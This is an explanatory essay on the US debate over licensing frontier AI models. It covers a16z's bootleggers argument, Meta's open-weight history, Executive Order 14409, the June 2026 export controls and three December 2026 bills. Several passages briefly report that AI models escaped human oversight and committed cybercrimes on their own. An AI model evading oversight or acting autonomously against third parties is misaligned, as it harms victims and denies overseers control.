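# Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and open-source advocates against AI licensing

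## What an AI licence would require, and who opposes it

An AI licensing regime bars anyone from developing or releasing an AI model without first getting approval from a government body. The United States had no such law in early December 2026, but Congress had three proposals before it that would let the government block a dangerous model, one of which would require approval before release. The executive branch had already forced two models offline that June and persuaded the maker of a third to hold back its full launch.

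The best-known opponents of licensing are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Meta, and a large, loosely organised group of open-source developers. They have fought the idea since 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. They argue that licences would protect the companies already in the lead and end the public release of models. Both arguments depend on what a licence would require, and people on all sides use the word "licence" loosely.

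### The parts of a licence

A licensing law must first define which developers it covers, since hardly anybody wants a student's class project to need a permit. Legislators usually set a threshold in computing power, revenue or spending. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sorted developers this way, though it did not license models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists three tiers: developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, "large" developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and a top tier of roughly five companies, for which the revenue and spending thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. A licensing law would differ greatly depending on which of these tiers it covered.

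The developer then has to submit a written account of the risks, its own test results, or the model itself. A government laboratory, a private firm with government accreditation, or the developer under supervision tests the model. An official decides whether to grant the licence, using a standard that the law either spells out or leaves to the agency. The law also has to specify whether a developer that is refused can retrain the model and reapply, go to court, or keep using the model inside the company in the meantime.

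Under a licensing law, a developer cannot release a model until the agency approves it, whereas the other common kinds of rule let the developer release it if the agency does nothing.

Registration only tells the government who is building AI. The July FRONTIER Act would have created a public registry of the larger developers and made them disclose their owners. Disclosure rules require more information. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier-AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and developers there don't need approval. Audits add an outside check, though sometimes only of whether a company follows its own rules. Under the July bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an auditor would certify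 that a large developer complied with the framework it had published. Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. A company could register, publish the required information, pass its audit and buy insurance, and still release a model that every official who examined it considered dangerous.

The term "licensing" can be confusing here because the July bill did contain a licensing regime, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes, but the licences were for private testing firms (independent verification organisations, or IVOs). The bill also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a model. That is a serious power, but it differs from a developer licence because developers can release a model without permission unless the government acts to stop them.

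### Open weights and the interests of the opponents

Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, so they can withdraw it after launch. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for other people to download, run privately and modify, though the training data and code may stay secret. Because nobody can recall those copies, a government's last chance to check an open model is before its release. Licensing therefore burdens open models more than closed ones.

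a16z invests in startups, which it calls Little Tech to set them apart from the largest technology companies. A startup that trains its own advanced model might have to apply for a licence. One that builds products on other people's models wants a wide choice of cheap ones. The firm's stated principle is that government should regulate use, not development: the law should punish people who do harm with AI and leave the building of models alone. That rules out a licence of any design, including a cheap and quick one.

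Meta can afford lawyers and testing staff as well as anyone. But it has published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and a regulator could approve a model for sale through a company's own servers while refusing to let the company release the weights. Open-source developers mostly build on weights that somebody else has trained. Few of them would ever cross a threshold that legislators set for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but they could lose the supply of weights they build on.

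### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration resisted almost anything that might slow AI developers down. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was notably good at hacking, and the White House began drafting an order on the most capable models. The president withdrew a first version on May 21, reportedly out of concern that it would hinder American companies against Chinese ones. That draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days.

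The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say on which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The model next goes to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together, before its broad release. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

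They also attached no penalty to staying out, though lawyers at Skadden warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still judged the American approach light-touch compared with the European Union's binding rules.

Ten days after the signing, on June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable 5, the derivative that Anthropic had opened to the public. Export controls ordinarily restrict what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but these ended all public access and stayed in force until June 30. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the terms for lifting them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address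 security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". This gave the government a say over the release of future models, which is roughly the power a licensing body has.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Altman publicly called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

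The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that all this amounts to licensing. The Center, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But it argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it, and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to everyone else. Rinehart, writing from the right for AEI, reaches nearly the same conclusion and calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". The administration describes it as a voluntary framework and, in Anthropic's case, an agreement.

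The arrangement has most of the parts of a licence. The NSA decides what is covered, the developer hands over the model, and the government tests it. The order makes no provision for refusal, but Commerce showed that it could use a separate power to the same end. Section 3(c), which limits only how officials may read that one section, did not prevent this. The arrangement lacks a published standard and a clear way to contest the outcome.

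The evidence is thinner than the label suggests, though, consisting mainly of one company that the government compelled and one that it asked. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing makes that a reasonable guess, but OpenAI itself spoke only of a request. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. So outsiders cannot count how many launches since July have waited for consent. Some close observers think the practice has continued. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote in December that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

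Critics can object to the June arrangement without objecting to licences. The Center objects that one president holds the power in secret and could clear one company's model while holding back a rival's. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. a16z's principle would rule out that power too, at least where it stops a release before anyone has misused the model.

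### Three bills in December 2026

By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). More detailed proposals followed. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day (both announcements carried by Targeted News Service). Representative Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

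All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over what a developer must do before release, as Hashim and colleagues describe.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
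| What stands between a finished model and release | Government approval | Government testing and binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary may block | No binding federal safety standards; the government may block dangerous models |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Both parties | Democrat |

Only MONITOR is a licensing bill in the strict sense, but SAFE comes close. Under SAFE, evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally, and the model would have to meet the government's standards. A developer might therefore wait as long as it would for a licence, even though SAFE doesn't require one.

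SAFE goes further than a licence to release models because it would also regulate their development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep human oversight at set levels. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the sponsors promised civil penalties in their November outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the draft would take 18 months to take effect, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

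The level of danger a bill requires before the government may step in can matter as much as the choice between a licence and a veto. The July text of Obernolte and Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. A regulator that had to meet that threshold would probably block very few models.

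### What approval could do that disclosure cannot

Much of the supporters' case is about timing. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a developer publish its transparency report at launch, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If such a report reveals a danger, somebody still has to stop the release, and by then it is too late to stop the release of open weights.

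Supporters also distrust standards that companies write for themselves. On September 16 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The groups cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The coalition wanted models examined before internal deployment too, because a report on a public launch reveals little about a model that does its damage before anyone outside the company can use it. Its letter asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, but not licences. SAFE would seem to meet most of these demands without requiring a licence.

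Schiff favours independent monitors inside AI companies, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he wrote that only legislation could require every company to have them. He had social media in mind, where in his view Congress failed by leaving the industry to regulate itself.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful AI models on the grounds that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison fits medicines better than cars. The Food and Drug Administration approves a new medicine before sale, and MONITOR resembles that. For crash safety, however, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the regulator can order a recall afterwards, which is a precedent for binding standards but not for a licence.

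A harder problem for supporters is that reliable tests may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, found that the framework's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, relied on methods nobody had developed. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, cited the same gap as a reason to license private verifiers instead of simply funding CAISI to run the tests. Third Way adds that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessment. An agency that had to grant or refuse licences under those conditions would rely heavily on its officials' judgement, which is what critics disliked about what happened in June 2026. Supporters can reply that a developer launching without a licence would rely on the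 same poor tests and have a commercial reason to interpret the results generously.

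## The argument that licensing protects the largest companies

Andreessen Horowitz's oldest objection to licensing is about who gains from it, so better tests would not persuade the firm to support it. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made this objection in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

### Baptists, bootleggers and Little Tech

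Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted less legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from competition by startups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right, so his argument would still apply if AI were dangerous.

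His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the banking reform that followed the financial crisis. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. That doesn't show that the law made them grow. A better test is whether new banks stopped opening, since a bank needs a charter, a kind of licence, to operate. The number of new banks fell from well over 100 a year to less than one. But *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) models decisions to open banks from 1976 to 2013 and estimates that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, given low interest rates and a weak economy.

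Andreessen was more specific about the costs on a podcast that summer, Fortune (2023) reported. He said an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers", staff hired from government and long compliance checklists. a16z declined to name the big companies he had in mind.

In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which 404 Media covered under a headline about AI regulation being a form of murder. He wrote that "deceleration" of AI leads to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. He never mentioned licensing, but he would presumably call a licensing delay deceleration, so the headline is a fair inference. He listed among his enemies regulatory capture (companies shaping the rules meant to govern them), cartels, and the Precautionary Principle, which holds that a new technology should wait until somebody has shown it to be safe and which licensing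 would write into law.

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, turned the argument into a political programme. Incumbents, they wrote, seek "a wall of laws and regulations" that startups cannot climb. They gave AI regulation one line and offered no figures for what compliance costs. They also objected to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups. Such sales pay venture investors well but leave the market more concentrated, which is an odd thing to defend if concentration is the worry. (The usual defence is that fewer people would found companies they couldn't sell.)

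Karpf (2024) calls the firm's agenda self-serving in his title, *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) adds that Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, a large company. Both are reasons to check the firm's claims about costs, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

a16z's alternative, regulating use and not development, goes back to the 2023 essay, which a16z published on its site. Hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, Andreessen argued, and if somebody finds a new bad use for AI, the law can ban that use. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar case for relying on existing law in *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), an a16z podcast with Jaffee and Puccini.

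On June 13, 2026, the day after the export controls on Anthropic's models, Andreessen posted on X both for and against AI regulation. *A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation* (2026), in the Metaverse Post, reported that he opposed bureaucratic rules but supported basic safety standards and protection against fraud. Coinlive, relying on the outlet Odaily, described the post as satire. The satirical reading fits better. By Coinlive's account, the half in favour of regulation praises a large compliance industry and social redistribution, neither of which a16z is likely to want. The two-sided form also resembles a famous comic speech about Prohibition from 1952, in which the Mississippi legislator Noah Sweat declared himself against whiskey if that meant the devil's brew, and for it if that meant the oil of conversation. The post is therefore poor evidence that Andreessen now supports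 any particular AI rule.

### What a licence might cost a startup

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Getting approval costs money and takes time, and much of the cost is the same for a small applicant as for a large one.
2. A large company can spread the cost over more sales and live off its existing products while it waits.
3. Large companies also help write the rules.
4. Fewer startups therefore enter the market.
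5. With fewer rivals, the established companies can charge more.

The costs of a licence could keep startups out even if officials designed it with no help from industry. Industry influence over the rules would make matters worse, and there are ordinary reasons to expect it. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who lack expertise and turn for help to the companies they mean to regulate. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, recalls such meetings from the companies' side. He says people would add a disclosure requirement, then ask companies to do a little more, and nobody in the room spoke for startups. Reason sees a related danger in regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out new products alongside officials and can learn what their competitors are building.

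This example uses invented numbers to compare how licensing might affect a startup and a large developer. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests, staff and legal fees and takes 90 days to get. The startup has $60 million in the bank, spends $4 million a month and has nothing to sell until its model comes out. The large developer has $20 billion in the bank, and its new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month.

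| Illustrative figures | Startup | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $5 million (8% of cash) | $5 million (0.025% of cash) |
| 90-day wait | $12 million in running costs | $600 million in lost sales |
| Total | $17 million (28% of cash) | $605 million (3% of cash) |

The licence cuts from 15 months to less than 11 the time the startup has to find customers before its money runs out.

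Waiting for a licence costs both companies more than applying for one, and the wait costs the large developer far more dollars than the smaller one. So a company that wanted licensing to keep out rivals would want a licence that was expensive but quickly granted. Altman disliked even the roughly two-week delay to GPT-5.6's broad launch.

The result changes if the law exempts smaller developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Act doesn't require licences, but a licensing law could use the same threshold. The startup would then pay nothing and launch at once, while the large developer would still lose $605 million, so the law would give the startup a competitive advantage.

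Smaller companies would still face some burdens. A startup that builds its product on the large developer's model would also have to wait for that model, and might pay part of the developer's licensing costs through higher prices. Corporate customers might begin to ask every supplier for a licence, even where the law didn't require one. A company approaching $500 million in revenue would have some reason to limit its growth or sell itself to a larger one, although the $5 million application would cost only about 1% of that revenue.

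What the threshold measures also matters. A threshold based on computing power would cover a young company that raised billions and trained a huge model before it had much revenue. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, both backed by a16z, raised billions early on. A revenue threshold would exempt such companies, but it would also leave potentially dangerous models unexamined. The worry about entrenchment is most plausible for these startups, because they have a real chance of catching up with the leaders.

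### What large developers have asked for

The bootlegger theory fitted the facts fairly well in 2023. That May, Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The same month Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, published *Governing AI*, which proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. Microsoft was one of the few companies that owned such data centres.

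Altman also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects, and Fortune (2023) noted that he, like Andreessen, opposed regulatory capture. His proposed threshold would have protected most startups, but not the next company trying to build a model as good as OpenAI's.

The large companies never agreed on licensing, however. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred to work through existing agencies, and Meta has opposed licensing throughout. Microsoft's position later shifted. In November 2024 its leaders joined Andreessen and Horowitz in a statement, a16z's *AI for Startups*, which favoured market-based approaches to safety, including open-source AI. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

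Anthropic has kept asking for rules. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) summed up its message in June 2026 as "Regulate us, please" and thought it worked as marketing because the company meant it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but a thriving industry can still be closed to newcomers. For example, two companies build most of the world's large airliners.

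Anthropic's own draft bill didn't propose a licensing agency. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic may still benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, but a company trying to shut out startups would have asked for more than this. On the whole, the record supports the claim that large developers try to shape the rules, but not that they consistently want licences.

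### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required AI developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, but it would not have required a license. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over severe harms. Martin Casado, an a16z partner, called it the worst of that year's AI proposals because of the liability it would create, Fortune (2024) reported. He compared it to policing software developers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose startup a16z had funded, warned that the bill would harm small companies and academic research.

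The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model with a large amount of computing power. The startup in the example above, with $60 million in the bank, couldn't have trained a covered model. It could have adapted one, but the bill would have applied only if it spent more than a sixth of its money doing so. The claim that SB 1047 would directly burden ordinary startups was wrong. The bill's opponents had a stronger argument when they said that startups might lose access to other companies' open models.

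OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic offered only cautious support after amendments, which suggests that most of the leading companies did not expect the bill to protect them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September for a reason nearly opposite to a16z's. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

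Perault later raised the same worry about another California bill, SB 813, under which private bodies would certify AI developers. He said on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the cost of complying could favour incumbents. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought their remaining disagreements were largely empirical.

### Evidence from medical devices and data protection

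Nobody has yet measured how AI licensing affects competition, so the evidence must come from other industries. Medical devices are the closest match, because the US Food and Drug Administration must approve high-risk devices before sale. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) compared the first device of each kind with those that followed. The first devices spent 34% longer in the approval process, an extra 7.2 months. She estimated the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind, as a16z would predict.

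But the delays had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they shrank when the regulator published objective guidelines. That suggests an AI licensing agency could help startups a good deal by stating its requirements clearly. It would probably struggle to do so at first because the tests are still unsettled, and its earliest applicants might have difficulty.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) directly measured how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, changed concentration among the outside technology suppliers that websites use for things like advertising and analytics. The study tracked more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, they had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration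 among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half.

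These results are a serious warning about any rule that applies to small companies. The GDPR covers most organisations that handle Europeans' personal data, with only modest relief for small ones. A licence that applied to five or ten AI developers could hardly halve the number of new entrants, because very few entrants would need one. But for those that did, a licence could be harsher than the GDPR, because they would have to wait for it, whereas an app developer could keep selling while it worked on compliance.

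The studies offer less support for the last step of a16z's argument, that prices would rise. Cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge, and a licence would let those companies charge more mainly if it also removed the open models from the market.

### Harms that punishment cannot reach

A licence that protected large companies might still be worth having if nothing else would prevent a disaster. Whether a16z's alternative could prevent one depends on how well punishment after the event works. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when holding people liable for the harm they do is enough, without regulating them beforehand. Liability works well when people understand the risks of their own activity better than a regulator would. It is also cheaper to run, since courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. It works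 badly when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape being sued.

AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which supports a16z's argument. But liability handles the worst harms badly. Nobody could pay the damages from an engineered epidemic, and the threat of prison won't deter an attacker who is willing to die. If the attacker ran a copy of an open model on private hardware, investigators might never identify them.

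This is even harder when models act on their own. In 2023 Andreessen assumed that people would always control AI, which would mean there is always somebody to prosecute. But in September 2026 the coalition told Senate leaders about models that had committed cybercrimes on their own, and it isn't obvious which user a prosecutor should charge in cases like those. Making the developer liable would solve that problem, but Casado liked that feature of SB 1047 least, though he conceded it was "maybe" worth doing for AI.

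a16z replies partly by asking for evidence. Andreessen wanted to know what testable hypothesis lay behind the fear of catastrophe, and how anyone would recognise that danger was near. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, argued that lawmakers should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do without it. These are reasonable demands, and the government's classified tests of hacking ability are an attempt to meet them in one area. They are harder to meet for a danger that nobody has seen yet, and a policy of waiting for proof could fail badly if the first clear evidence were the disaster itself.

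Andreessen's other reply is that defenders can use the same technology. AI that finds flaws in software can also help fix them, and he wanted a major effort to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. But defenders need time to do that. The early access that Executive Order 14409 offers to "trusted partners" gives them some time, but only because everyone else has to wait for the model. a16z could accept that wait only if the developer chose it freely.

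## The argument that licensing would end open-weight releases

Even a free licence granted the same day could come with conditions that stop a company from publishing its weights. Regulators usually want a developer to keep supervising a product after launch, which a company can do if it hosts the model but mostly can't once it has given the weights away.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's servers, so the company can log it, run a separate filter on the answer, ban the customer, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. Somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without these controls. The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which further training can weaken or remove.

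### Which duties a publisher could meet

| Possible licence condition | Company that hosts its model | Company that publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the training and the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Submit the model for testing before release | Yes | Yes, but the tests must cover modified versions too |
| Guard the weights against theft | Yes | Only until release |
| Watch for misuse and report it | Yes | Only on its own servers |
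| Keep safeguards working | Largely | No |
| Correct or withdraw the model | Yes | It can offer a new version but can't recall the old one |
| Answer for modified versions | Yes, since it controls most of them | It could pay damages but couldn't prevent the harm |

So a publisher could meet almost any duty that ends at release. Testing would need some adjustment, because an attacker would modify the model. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe training the model to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling, and it added little to what other open models could do. A licensing agency could require the same exercise from every applicant.

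A bill's wording could matter a good deal to publishers of open models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counted unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Open licences generally permit modification, so ordinary changes presumably wouldn't count, but a publisher would rarely learn of a change that broke its terms. The text also excluded information from catastrophic risk if people could already find it in similar form, unless they could find it only in another foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). An American publisher therefore couldn't defend its model by showing that a Chinese open model already gave the same answers, which is close to the opposite of the marginal-risk test that Casado wanted.

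### The SAFE AI Act and responsibility for modified models

None of the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe in the SAFE AI Act draft bans open weights. Most open models are well behind the frontier and should have little trouble meeting the draft's safety standards, if it covers them at all.

Officials would probably judge an open model close to the frontier more strictly than a hosted model with the same abilities. The draft's emergency powers are meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the November announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. A company can obey an emergency order by switching off a hosted model. Once the weights are public, the order could shut down the publisher's own service and perhaps copies hosted by American firms, but not a copy on somebody's private machine. This gives officials good reason to refuse approval in doubtful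 cases.

The draft's liability rule, which covers models' unintended actions against third parties, is harder to assess. If a criminal directs an open model to attack a hospital, the rule may not apply, because the user intended the attack. But if a stranger retrains the model and it then attacks the hospital without instructions, someone has to decide whether it is still the original developer's model or now the stranger's.

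Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, answers this in his own draft statute, which treats whoever fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the new version. The original publisher would remain responsible for the version it released. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes nearly the opposite view in a model bill for state legislatures. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect and could recover the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain.

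Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected cost is $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. A company that sells access can add this to its prices, but a publisher that gives the weights away has no sales from which to recover it, and a university would probably not release its model.

SAFE wouldn't displace stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls it a floor, so a state could add the Institute's rule. On its own, the draft seems likely to stop the release of weights for models with dangerous abilities but leave most other open models alone. The claim that it would end open-weight releases is much stronger if its liability rule also covers versions that other people make from the weights.

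### Meta's case in 2024 and its practice since

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix. He argued that organisations want to adapt a model to their own data and run it without handing that data to a supplier or depending on the supplier's prices and rules.

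Mark Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta benefited from releasing its models openly. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want a rival to have the same power over its AI. Since Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders could inspect open models, and that large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to defend against smaller attackers. He expected China to steal closed models anyway, so keeping them closed would mainly deprive American startups and universities. This last argument is weak because a government that steals the weights will probably guard them, whereas publication makes them available to every criminal with the hardware to run them.

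A year later he was more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights closed and said it hoped to open later versions. PPC Land reported that by July Meta was offering developers Muse Spark 1.1 and framing it in terms of American leadership in AI.

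Meta has moved towards the approach of OpenAI and Google, which publish some models and keep their best ones closed. This doesn't refute the 2024 essay, since organisations still gain from having weights they can adapt. But Meta's opposition to licensing can no longer rest mainly on its own open releases, because a licence would apply to its closed Muse models too. Now that Meta offers those models to developers, giving away a comparable one would also cost it more.

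### Independent advocates

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but thought that tight private control of AI was dangerous too. They wanted outsiders to be able to study the technology and hold its makers to account. a16z makes some of the same points about concentrated control, though unlike Mozilla it has a portfolio of startups to protect.

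Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, joined several other organisations that year in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked European legislators to set requirements in proportion to a project's role and resources, and to allow models to be tested in real conditions. They didn't ask for model development to be left unregulated. A rule against unsafe development could satisfy them if it treated a volunteer project differently from a large company, but it would conflict with a16z's principle.

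These groups also define openness more strictly than Meta does. EleutherAI published the training data and many intermediate versions of its Pythia models so that researchers could study how a model learns. Meta kept Llama's training data private and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to find out where a dangerous ability came from.

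*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, examined how much risk open models add beyond that of existing technology, such as web search and closed models. Most studies of misuse hadn't measured this, the paper found, so the evidence couldn't support a confident answer either way. This criticism applies equally to Zuckerberg's assurances and the warnings he was answering.

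### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the argument urgent in July 2026. The model was cheaper than its American competitors, and American companies were increasingly choosing such alternatives, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

On July 20, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's account of the report, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials worried about innovation had blocked each plan, but some of them had since left. One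 unnamed source said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. If named sources confirmed this claim, it would be good evidence for the bootlegger theory.

Four days later Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, published an industry letter it had organised, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, save the most expensive models for the hardest problems, and avoid dependence on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for startups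 and researchers, and for no "premature restrictions" on open models.

The signatories also defended distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap models. The signatories wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying and no broad limits on the technique.

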